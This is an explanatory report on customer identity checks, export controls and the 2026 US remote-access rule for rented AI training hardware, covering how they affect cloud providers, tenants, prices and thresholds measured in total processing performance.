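# Customer checks and safety conditions on rented AI compute: their effect on prices and on control of frontier training hardware

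## Renting and owning AI training hardware

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia supplies most of these chips. A leading model needs tens of thousands of them in one place. Few developers can pay for such a site up front, so many rent. The provider operates the machines, and the developer, its tenant, runs its own software on them over a network. This arrangement is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS) or, more loosely, "the cloud".

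When a developer rents AI training hardware, the provider can set terms for its use. It may require customers to identify themselves, limit how much compute they use, or forbid some uses. Some governments now want providers to set such terms on their behalf.

### From chip designer to tenant

Nvidia designs the B200, a recent GPU, and other firms fabricate the silicon and package and test the finished chip. A server maker then builds it into a rack with dozens of others. Dell does this for CoreWeave, a US company that mainly rents out GPUs, according to notes by the researcher Glenn Lockwood. Each of these firms knows its own buyer and how much the buyer ordered, and can refuse the sale, but loses most of its control at delivery. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), which proposed customer checks for the cloud, pointed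 out that nobody can recall an exported chip or control its use afterwards.

The building that houses the rack may belong to another party. CoreWeave owns some of its data centres and leases others, and its rent costs were about $249 million higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (CoreWeave, 2026). A landlord can meter the electricity and can in principle cut it off, but cannot see the software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, encountered this division of roles in January 2025, when it drew up a licensing scheme for data centres that it has since rescinded. One party might own the building, another guard it, another own the servers and another use them, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

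Next comes the provider, which operates the GPU and decides who may log in. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, went through what a provider can technically observe, and the answer is a good deal, though with a hard edge. It has the tenant's billing details and can verify its identity. It knows how many chips the tenant used and for how long, because it bills on that basis, and from there it can estimate the size of a training run:

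total operations ≈ number of chips × hours × peak operations per chip per hour × share of the peak actually reached

A cloud provider can probably tell a large training run from a model answering users' queries by the pattern of hardware use. It cannot check what the tenant trained the model on, or whether the tenant ran a particular safety test, unless it looks directly at the tenant's code and data. Heim and colleagues thought that "confidential computing" might eventually remove this limit by letting a tenant prove such facts without revealing anything else.

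Providers can close an account at once, and they routinely do. But when Heim and colleagues wrote, providers could not shut down one dangerous model while leaving the tenant's other work running, because that too would require seeing inside the workload.

The tenant knows everything about its own project and can halt it at any time, but it loses the hardware as soon as the provider revokes access. If the tenant resells capacity or trains a model for someone else, the provider knows the tenant but not the real user. A developer can also split its work among several providers, so that each sees only a modest customer.

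Proposals for oversight repeatedly focus on the compute provider because it has some power to block access and some knowledge of how the hardware is used. Firms at the start of the supply chain can block a sale but know little about what happens to the hardware afterwards. The tenant knows exactly how it uses the hardware but has no reason to report on itself.

### Three kinds of owner

Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies. Jander (2025), in *CoreWeave IPO Filing Offers a Glimpse Inside*, lists Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Google and Oracle, and contrasts them with companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, known in the industry as neoclouds, including CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda and Vultr. Neoclouds depend on GPU rental, which is only one of a hyperscaler's many businesses, and they often borrow heavily to buy the chips. CoreWeave had about $46.9 billion of debt in November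 2026, more than its market value at the time, and bought most of its chips from Nvidia, according to IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026).

The third kind of owner is an AI developer that has built its own cluster of linked machines for its own models. Meta has long used most of its compute this way. The developer rents nothing out, so a rule that covers only "customers" would not apply to it. Heim and colleagues wanted oversight to cover such clusters too, so that a developer could not avoid it by labelling its use "internal".

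In practice the categories overlap. Microsoft rents out compute on an enormous scale, but it was also CoreWeave's biggest customer, accounting for 62% of the company's 2024 revenue, as Fortune (2025) reported from the prospectus. SpaceX acquired Colossus 1, a cluster in Tennessee with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, when it merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In May 2026 it rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor, according to NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026). By November Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026), and SpaceX was earning more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026). This suggests that a company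 can move from developer to provider in a few months, so regulators who sort firms by type would have to update their classifications as firms change.

### Paying by use and paying regardless

A tenant can rent on demand, paying for what it uses and leaving when it likes, or sign a committed contract that reserves capacity for years. CoreWeave's contracts typically run two to five years and are "take-or-pay", a term from its prospectus quoted in CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave's S-1* (2025). Under such a contract, a tenant that reserves 1,000 GPUs and uses 600 still pays for 1,000. In return, it gets a claim on particular machines. Lockwood describes a guarantee of exclusive access to perhaps 95% of the contracted GPUs in any month.

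CoreWeave earned 96% of its 2024 revenue from committed contracts rather than on-demand rental, and its average contract, weighted by size, lengthened from four years to five during 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. In its third-quarter results, CoreWeave (2026) said it expected about $132.5 billion from contracts already signed by the end of September 2026. That is roughly nine years of revenue at the quarter's rate of $3.66 billion, though the company is growing fast and would expect to work through the backlog much sooner. CoreWeave is only one neocloud, so these figures show how large tenants buy from it but do not describe the whole market.

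An on-demand customer who dislikes a new check can leave the same day, and the provider can change its prices just as quickly. Under a five-year contract, the price is already set, and who pays for a new legal duty depends on the contract's terms. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) advised cloud companies and their customers to add clauses on possible access restrictions before any such restrictions existed. CoreWeave also finances part of its growth with loans backed by its customer contracts. A provider with such loans has a reason to hesitate before removing a large customer.

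### Why selling a chip needed a licence and renting it did not

An export control is a legal requirement that a seller get a government's permission, usually a licence, before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Whether the seller needs permission depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The US controls are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used since 2022 to keep the most capable AI chips out of China.

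All of this depends on the definition of "export", which was written with shipments in mind. In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether the definition covered grid and cloud computing, then fairly new businesses. BIS (2009) replied that it did not, because a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user. The service itself therefore falls outside the regulations, and the provider has no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. The provider is also not the exporter of any computation results the user sends abroad.

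A provider still needed a BIS licence if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability that it would. Giving a customer controlled software could also count as an export. But these limits depended on what the provider knew, and BIS did not generally require it to find out more.

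The facts behind that opinion look dated. The company had described a shifting pool of machines in which nobody could tell which user was on which system, and had said it could not see what customers ran. A tenant with exclusive use of thousands of identifiable GPUs is a different kind of customer. But the legal reasoning did not depend on the size of the rental or the power of the chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) used it again when asked about cloud software that users do not download.

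After 2022, a Chinese company that could not buy the best Nvidia chips could generally still rent them in a third country, as Latham & Watkins note. Egan and Heim found it ironic that the law was stricter about sales than rentals, since a sale is irreversible, while a provider keeps control of rented compute and can measure it or switch it off at any moment.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argued that rented American chips were helping China pursue its AI ambitions and that the law should treat cloud compute like physical chips. Egan and Heim wanted providers to identify their largest customers and cut off the dangerous ones. They opposed a blanket ban, which they expected to take business from US providers and push China towards its own hardware. The disagreement is partly about whether a provider would notice a dangerous tenant and act in time, and whether a tenant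 that loses access could rent or buy compute elsewhere.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to give BIS explicit power over remote access, meaning the use of chips in someone else's data centre over a network. The Senate had not passed the bill by November, when BIS issued the remote-access rule without it. The rule has been in force since 19 November 2026. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a significant exception to the 2009 guidance. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that it also places new restrictions on chip designers, fabricators and packagers, as well as covering companies that rent out compute.

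### Four kinds of condition

The conditions that a government or a seller can attach to rented compute fall into four kinds.

- Identity checks establish who a customer is and who owns it. Under the remote-access rule, BIS expects chip exporters to keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
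- Limits on who may rent, and how much, follow from identity. The same rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (BIS's measure of computing power, summed over the chips), or about 750 Nvidia H100s by the estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).
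- Safety conditions depend on how the tenant builds or uses AI. SpaceX can reportedly take its capacity back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, though NDTV gives that clause only as an allegation.
- Reporting duties require someone to pass information to a government. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, as The Vanguard USA reported.

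The first kind is usually called a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a practice cloud policy borrowed from banking. The second depends on it, since a provider can hardly cap a Chinese company's use without knowing which of its customers are Chinese. A provider can do both using ownership records and its own bills, although a determined customer can hide behind a shell company. Safety conditions require more information. Heim and colleagues suggest, for example, that a provider could withhold a large block of GPUs until the developer proves it has notified the government of a training run, which the provider could check with little more than a document. But a provider could not tell from its usage records whether a model has harmed humanity or is about to.

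### Who pays, and who ends up in control

Each of these conditions costs providers money. Providers must hire people to check ownership, wait for licences, and turn some tenants away, perhaps leaving GPUs idle. They can absorb the cost or try to recover it by charging tenants more. Economists call the share of the cost that reaches the buyer's price the pass-through. In this market, the pass-through depends partly on how much capacity tenants have already locked in at agreed prices, and on whether they could buy their own chips instead.

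Control of the hardware can be split among several parties. CoreWeave may own a GPU, for example, while a tenant has the sole right to use it for five years, the building's landlord can turn off the power, and BIS can refuse a required licence. Conditions on rented compute could shift any of these powers without any chips being sold. They might also send tenants to providers in countries with looser rules, a risk that Heim and colleagues acknowledged, or favour the companies that can best afford the paperwork. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected little effect on competition, because the measures they had in mind would affect only the largest providers and those tenants whose projects cost tens of millions of dollars or more. A threshold of 750 H100s is well below the scale they were writing about.

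## Customer checks by cloud providers

A US cloud provider normally asks a new customer for an email address and a way to pay. Beyond that, practice varied by company, according to comments the Commerce Department received after it asked the public about possible identity rules in September 2021. Banks ask for much more because the law requires it. Most proposals for checks on compute customers start from the questions banks ask, but they work less well where renting out GPUs differs from holding deposits.

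### A threshold, and what happens above it

In their 2023 scheme, Egan and Heim proposed that cloud providers identify any customer using more than a set amount of compute, leaving smaller customers unaffected. They suggested starting at about the amount used to train the leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million to train. Very few customers had projects of that size, and those few could cope with some paperwork.

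They wanted government and industry to review the threshold regularly. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, which is a reason to lower it, but it could be raised if society becomes better at handling the risks. Training compute was also doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace, the largest runs would use 8 to 64 times as much compute after three years, and a fixed threshold would cover far more developers than its designers intended.

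A provider can't be sure in advance how much compute a customer will use. Egan and Heim thought this mattered less than it seems, because GPUs were scarce and anyone who wanted thousands of them had to negotiate with a sales team. For customers who grow gradually, the provider would keep a running total of their compute use, send warnings at perhaps 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached it without passing the checks. The total is a rough guide to the size of any one model, because developers refine and repeat their work, and a project can use two to four times the compute of the training run itself.

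For these checks, a provider would collect a company's proof of incorporation, registered address and directors' names. It would also collect the date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number of key staff and beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over the company or hold at least 25% of it. The provider would compare the answers with government registers, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and look into anyone the customer was subletting to. Egan and Heim expected this to be easy enough, since companies already give their banks the same information.

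After that, the provider would continue to monitor the customer at a high level. If a customer said it was answering users' queries but its hardware use looked like training, the provider would review the customer again. It would also keep records of the customers it had served and refused, to help investigators and to prove that it had done its job.

Officials would write a "high-risk" profile, and providers would report only the customers who fitted it. Possible signs include a name on a US sanctions list, strong ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, or a request for much more compute than the leading models had needed. The last sign could easily point to a legitimate developer with an ambitious plan, but Egan and Heim included it because they hoped the scheme would warn the government of sudden advances in AI as well as of hostile customers.

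The government needs staff who can read these reports and act on them. Egan and Heim proposed a new unit in the Commerce Department that could order a provider to pause or stop service, fine providers that ignored the rules, and perhaps pay whistleblowers. Providers know their business far better than any regulator does, so the unit would bring in outside experts so that it didn't have to rely on the companies it oversaw.

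Egan and Heim acknowledged that some dangerous models, including ones that could help design biochemical weapons, need little compute and would fall below the threshold. They also acknowledged that customers might misstate their plans, move to a country with looser rules or hide behind a shell company. They hoped shell companies would be easier to detect under a rule, due in January 2024, requiring companies registered in the United States to tell the Treasury who controls them. The Treasury exempted US-formed companies from the rule in March 2025, so this safeguard is now much weaker.

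### The rule BIS proposed in January 2024

Egan and Heim noted that an executive order of January 2021 had already directed the Commerce Department to require US IaaS providers to identify their foreign customers. They suggested two tiers, with a light check for all customers and a thorough one for those above the threshold. BIS made a proposal a few months later that resembles the lower tier with an added reporting duty.

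The 2021 order addressed foreign hackers who rented American servers, launched attacks, and moved to other servers before investigators could catch up. A second order, in October 2023, added the training of large AI models and covered foreign resellers, which rent capacity from a US provider and sell it on. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed one rule to implement both orders. It would apply to US providers and US resellers of any size, and would include free trials. Foreign subsidiaries of US providers would be exempt.

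Each provider would write down and follow a "customer identification programme". The provider would begin by working out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If they were, it could stop there. From everyone else it would collect at least:

- a name and address, and for a company the names of its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment;
- an email address and telephone number;
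- the internet addresses from which the customer reached the account.

BIS left out national identity numbers because commenters had persuaded it that verifying them would be too burdensome. It therefore wanted less information about each person than Egan and Heim did, but wanted it for far more customers.

The provider would then check this information, with documents or by other means, until it reasonably believed it knew who the customer was. It would have to set out in its programme what it would do if the check failed, such as refusing, monitoring or closing the account. The provider would keep its records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Once a year it would certify to the Commerce Department that the programme was up to date, and state how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer.

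BIS wanted each programme to suit the provider's own risks. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* points out that a provider could do everything on the list and BIS could still find its programme inadequate. A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks by showing that it had good measures against abuse of its service.

A US provider could do business only with foreign resellers that ran an equivalent programme, and would have to give BIS a copy of a reseller's programme within ten days of a request. If the provider received evidence that a reseller had no working programme, it would have 30 days to end the relationship.

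The AI part of the proposal was less detailed. A provider would have to report when it knew that a deal with a foreign customer could let that customer train a large model capable of assisting cyberattacks. "Knew" had much the same broad meaning as in the export regulations, so a provider could not avoid reporting by deliberately ignoring evidence. The report would contain little more than the customer's identifying details and the fact that a training run existed. BIS gave no figure for "large" and planned to publish technical conditions later, possibly including an amount of compute. Without them, a provider could not tell which of its customers it would have to report. BIS asked the public whether reports should contain more information and invited suggestions about warning signs.

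BIS also proposed "special measures" that would let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or restrict accounts. One measure would apply to people in a foreign country where significant numbers of people used or resold US cloud services for cyberattacks. The other would apply to a particular foreign person with a pattern of doing so. The Secretary would first have to investigate, consult departments including State, Treasury and Defense, and consider the harm to US providers and to legitimate business. A measure would take effect 30 days after the Secretary published the decision. A hacker can change servers much faster than that, so the power looks more useful against persistent offenders than against an attack in progress.

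Several commenters had warned in 2021 that such measures would drive foreign customers to foreign providers. Some also doubted that identity checks would stop skilled hackers. SIIA (2024), a software industry association writing on behalf of several trade groups, again questioned whether the checks would be effective. It added that their privacy implications could erode foreign customers' trust in US providers, and asked BIS to handle the AI reports in a separate rule. These groups had a commercial interest in a lighter rule, but the request for a separate rule seems reasonable because BIS had yet to define much of the AI part.

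The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. It is unclear whether BIS had finalised the rule, withdrawn it or left it pending by December 2026. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which contained the instruction for the AI-training report and the reseller checks. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order, which he had signed at the end of his first term, so the basic identity check was still backed by an order.

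### What BIS expected the checks to cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) estimated that its proposed rule would cost the whole industry between about $277,000 and $171.7 million a year, with one-off costs spread over ten years at a 7% discount rate.

| Task | Low estimate per year | High estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Developing a programme | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
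| Checking new accounts | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the programme | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Annual certification | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Handling reports on resellers and AI training | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

The top of the range is more than 600 times the bottom, mostly because BIS did not know how many firms the rule would cover. It counted 25 cloud providers for the low estimate and added all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers for the high one, although it thought most of them did not resell cloud services. It also assumed 100 new accounts per firm per year at the low end and 1,000 at the high end, and up to three updates of the programme a year.

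BIS estimated that checking each new customer would cost about $39, based on 20 minutes of an operations manager's time at $118 an hour, including overheads. It estimated that writing the customer-check programme would take 80 hours, or $9,440.

Some of these assumptions look too low for a large provider. A hyperscaler probably opens far more than 1,000 foreign accounts a year, and checking a million would cost $39 million at BIS's rate. The estimate for account checks leaves out existing customers, although the rule would cover them. BIS included the cost of staff time but not software, and it did not estimate the cost of customers leaving.

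Even so, the high estimate averages about $93,000 per firm per year. CoreWeave took in that much every three or four minutes in the third quarter of 2026, but for a small reseller it might equal one employee's salary. BIS tried to ease the burden on resellers by letting them adopt their supplier's programme, but it assumed in its estimate that every firm writes its own.

### Checks attached to chip licences in January 2026

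In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a different approach to customer checks, using the chip's export licence. Until then it had presumed it would refuse licences to send Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case decisions on chips exported from the United States to China or Macau, if the exporter meets a list of conditions. Some conditions protect supply to American buyers. For instance, the combined computing power of a product's exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips.

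Other conditions concern the people who will use the chips once they are in a Chinese data centre:

- The exporter must obtain a description of the data centre's KYC procedures and send it to BIS. The procedures have to keep out military and military-intelligence users, weapons programmes and parties on certain US restricted lists.
- The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users that are in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.
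- If the data centre rents out compute, the exporter must verify that nobody there will pass on model weights to users the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and the condition covers any weights trained on the exported chips. Barred parties may not get remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips either.
- The exporter must describe the data centre's physical security.

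The condition on weights goes beyond anything in the 2024 proposal, because it covers what a tenant makes with the compute as well as the compute itself. The promise extends to the data centre's tenants, but it would be hard to enforce because a provider that respects their privacy might not notice one of them copying its own model off the servers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the required know-your-customer procedures "rigorous" in its introduction to the rule, and its press release said the Chinese purchaser must have adopted customer screening. The conditions require a description of the procedures but, unlike the 2024 proposal, set no minimum list of data or ownership percentage. BIS can still refuse a licence if the description doesn't satisfy it, and says it will routinely check what applicants certify. It expected 100 more applications a year and 28.3 extra hours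 of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application, which can hardly include the work of screening a data centre's customers.

The 2024 proposal would have put the duty on American companies, which BIS can fine. Here a Chinese data centre does the screening, an exporter passes on the description, and BIS reads it. Once the chips have arrived, BIS's main leverage over the data centre is refusing the next licence. That may be enough if the data centre wants more chips, but BIS is asking a company in China to turn away the Chinese military. BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 has since given chip sellers further duties concerning data centres in other countries.

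### What a bank sees and what a cloud provider sees

American banks must identify their customers and the owners of business customers, judge how risky each customer is, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). A cloud provider could take most of the same steps, but it would use different evidence.

Money laundering consists of moving money, and a bank can see the amount, date and recipient of each transfer, which the recipient's bank also records. A cloud provider normally sees only how a customer uses the hardware, and the bill for a model that forecasts the weather could be much the same as the bill for one that breaks into computers.

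Cloud providers have some advantages over banks in checking customers. A bank may discover that a transfer was criminal only after the recipient has spent the money. A large training run can last weeks or months on machines the provider controls, so the provider has time to ask questions and can stop the run partway through. Providers also meet their largest customers during contract negotiations, before the customers start work. These customers are few enough that a regulator could investigate each one, which a bank regulator could not do with depositors.

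The history of banking rules suggests that companies often ignore laws nobody enforces. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid being reported. Compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $40.7 billion for US financial institutions in 2022. BIS's highest figure for the cloud rule is less than half of one percent of that. Banks have many more customers and transactions to watch, which explains part of the gap, but BIS may also have been pricing a fairly superficial check.

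Banking also has international institutions that the compute industry lacked when Egan and Heim wrote. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, has set standards since 1989 and publicly names countries that fall short. Financial intelligence units from 166 jurisdictions share information through a second body. Egan and Heim wanted a similar international organisation for compute. Without one, a customer rejected in one country can apply to a provider in another.

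### Customers who split their work

US banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Some customers split large sums to avoid these reports, and Congress made that a crime. A compute threshold gives customers the same incentive to split their purchases. If a customer spreads one project evenly over four providers, each might see only a quarter of the threshold amount, which is below even the first warning level that Egan and Heim suggested.

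Part of their reply is that training a large model works best on one big cluster with fast connections between the chips, so dividing the work makes training slower and more difficult. This was a good argument in 2023, but every improvement in training across distant data centres weakens it, and it never applied to projects that divide naturally into separate pieces.

Egan and Heim therefore also wanted providers to share information about their customers. Competitors who do this risk breaking US antitrust law, so the government would have to say what it allows. It had done this before for cyber threats, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that well-designed information sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A technique called private set intersection could let two providers find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest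 of their lists. But it only finds entries that match, so a customer that uses a different company name with each provider would escape detection unless the providers also compared beneficial owners. The effectiveness of this defence against splitting therefore depends on the quality of the ownership checks.

Alternatively, providers could report usage to a government office that adds it up. The reports would have to start well below the threshold, because otherwise a customer who split the full amount equally across four accounts would never be reported. But starting lower means collecting information about many more customers who have done nothing unusual, and Egan and Heim had set their threshold high to leave those customers alone. It's hard to see how a scheme could detect split projects and still cover few customers.

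BIS's two sets of checks deal differently with customers who split a project among providers. The 2024 proposal set no minimum size for the identity check, so a foreign customer using four US providers would have to identify itself to each one. But each provider would report only the training it knew about, and BIS did not propose to combine the reports. Under the January 2026 conditions, BIS receives lists of Chinese remote users before the chips are exported and could in principle notice the same company on several lists, but the lists need not include how much compute each user will get. Neither approach helps with the part of a project that runs on hardware outside BIS's reach. To cover that part, Egan and Heim relied on persuading other governments to adopt matching checks.

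## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

The remote-access rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 15 November 2026, makes chip sellers responsible for finding out who is renting the hardware. Earlier proposals had left this to cloud providers. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits on access to American chips.

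BIS put the rule into force on 19 November but is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the text could still change. BIS announced that it had acted at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which wrote the rule. WilmerHale took this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China (National Law Review, 2026). Data centres in these countries rented compute to Chinese companies that could not buy the chips. Smugglers probably also took some of the chips on to China. The rule addresses worries about both renting and smuggling, but treats them separately. Most of what is new in it concerns renting.

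BIS had tried to control this trade before with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions for close allies, caps for most other countries and a presumption of refusal for the most sensitive ones. The rule was also meant to limit China's use of offshore data centres, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and for the next eighteen months exporters could not be sure which parts of the older guidance still applied. The remote-access rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

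### What a supplier has to find out

Suppose a server maker receives an order from a data centre in Japan. The server maker needs a BIS licence if it knows that the data centre gives or will give covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A covered company is one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Hong Kong counts as part of China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore a covered company, wherever it rents compute.

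The requirement applies to data centres in every foreign country, including close allies. It covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. BIS will decide licence applications case by case. The standing exceptions that sometimes remove the need for a licence do not apply.

As elsewhere in the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. BIS requires a seller that wants to claim ignorance to collect enough information about the data centre's customer checks to show whether people or companies in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide this, BIS presumes that the seller knows the chips are going to a forbidden use, and the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping them.

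In practice, this makes disclosure a condition of buying chips. A data centre with no Chinese customers could lose a shipment because it never asked who owned its customers.

The licence test depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but sellers must also check for ownership or control of any kind. BIS wants to catch companies that avoid the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Holland & Knight suggest that BIS may be extending the idea of an ultimate parent to include control without ownership. A start-up with its headquarters in Singapore and a controlling shareholder in Shanghai would be hard to classify, and a cautious seller would probably treat it as covered.

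The rule also covers compute that reaches a covered company through someone else. According to Holland & Knight, BIS would apply the rule to a customer from an unrestricted country if that customer used the compute to train AI models for a covered company, took part in such training, or provided models to a covered company (the rule's term for AI is "super intelligence"). Read literally, the last case could include a European developer that sells Chinese businesses access to its chatbot. The chip seller would then need to know about the data centre's customers and those customers' own clients. Heim and colleagues found that a provider cannot normally see whom a customer is working for, so this part of the check will depend heavily on what customers choose to tell their providers.

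Finally, if BIS sees an unacceptable risk of the forbidden use, it can notify a particular company that sending specified items to specified people or places requires a licence. BIS can therefore act against a suspicious data centre without waiting for a seller to reach the same conclusion.

### How much hardware the threshold allows

BIS works out a chip's TPP from the manufacturer's claims about its speed:

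TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bits per operation

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two operations, hence the 2. The number of bits measures how precisely the chip represents each number, so a chip that runs twice as fast at half the precision gets the same score.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the 758th H100 takes a data centre over the limit of 12,000,000 (12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96). BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware, so the H100 count and the other figures below are estimates from National Law Review.

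| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The limit is a fixed amount of computing power, so the permitted number of chips falls with each new generation. A data centre that replaced 700 H100s with 700 B300s for the same Chinese customer would go from just under the limit to more than three times the limit.

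At $7.19 an hour each, 223 B300s would cost about $1.2 million to rent for a month of 730 hours, and each extra dollar on the hourly price would add about $163,000. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX roughly a thousand times that $1.2 million each month. The threshold would be about a third of one percent of Colossus 1, the cluster Anthropic rents in Tennessee, even if every GPU there were an H100.

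It is hard to train a leading model on $1.2 million a month. At that rate, it would take about three and a half years to spend the $50 million that GPT-4 cost to train by one estimate, although newer chips do much more work for the money. A Chinese company could still run a modest AI service abroad or adapt an existing model while staying under the threshold. BIS set the threshold low enough for a medium-sized business to cross, whereas Egan and Heim had wanted one that only developers of leading models would meet.

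The Diffusion Rule let exporters send each customer up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The new threshold is less than half of that, and WilmerHale expect it to affect more companies. But the old limit applied to shipments to a buyer, while the new one applies to the access a data centre gives covered companies. A data centre may buy 100,000 GPUs without reaching the new threshold if all its customers are Japanese.

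BIS adds up the access that all covered companies receive at a data centre. Twenty Chinese customers with a dozen B300s each would together have 240 GPUs, which would put the data centre over the limit even though each customer is small. TPP also measures capacity rather than use over time, so the threshold appears to treat a customer who takes 300 B300s for a weekend like one who keeps them all year. A provider with many on-demand customers would have to watch the running total.

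BIS counts linked data centres as one. It defines them as sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", even if their only link is digital. This prevents a provider from putting 200 B300s for the same customer in each of five connected buildings. It could also severely restrict large cloud companies, which routinely move work between sites. If a hyperscaler's foreign data centres all count as linked, all the covered companies it serves share one allowance of 222 B300s across the whole network. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advised companies with several sites to consider separating the compute they provide to covered companies from the rest.

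A covered company can still split its rentals among unlinked providers. If it rented 200 B300s from each of five providers, it would have 54,000,000 TPP in total without any provider crossing the threshold. As with Egan and Heim's threshold, splitting works better for separate jobs than for one large training run, which BIS might argue links the sites.

### Chips that are already in a data centre

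Most export controls apply when goods leave the country or change hands. Chips last for years after that, and a data centre can change its customers quickly. BIS therefore treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a "transfer (in-country)", a term its regulations already use for changes inside a foreign country. For example, a data centre in Japan that had only Japanese customers when its chips arrived needs a licence before renting 300 B300s to a Chinese company.

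The duty falls on whoever possesses the chips or is responsible for them, even if they had no part in importing them. WilmerHale notes that the rule makes no exception for foreign data centres operated by US companies. A data centre also cannot avoid the rule by using foreign-made servers. BIS normally disregards small amounts of American content in foreign products, but it has removed that allowance for advanced chips that someone in the supply chain knows are going to a forbidden use.

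A company that exports chips without a licence must now tell the recipient that switching the chips to the forbidden use later would need BIS's authorisation, and that the recipient must follow BIS's guidance on checking customers, according to National Law Review. Without this notice, a foreign operator could claim it did not know about the rule.

A data centre that was already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule's effective date, by 17 February 2027, if it wants to continue. An application that BIS is still considering on that date may not be enough. An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions".

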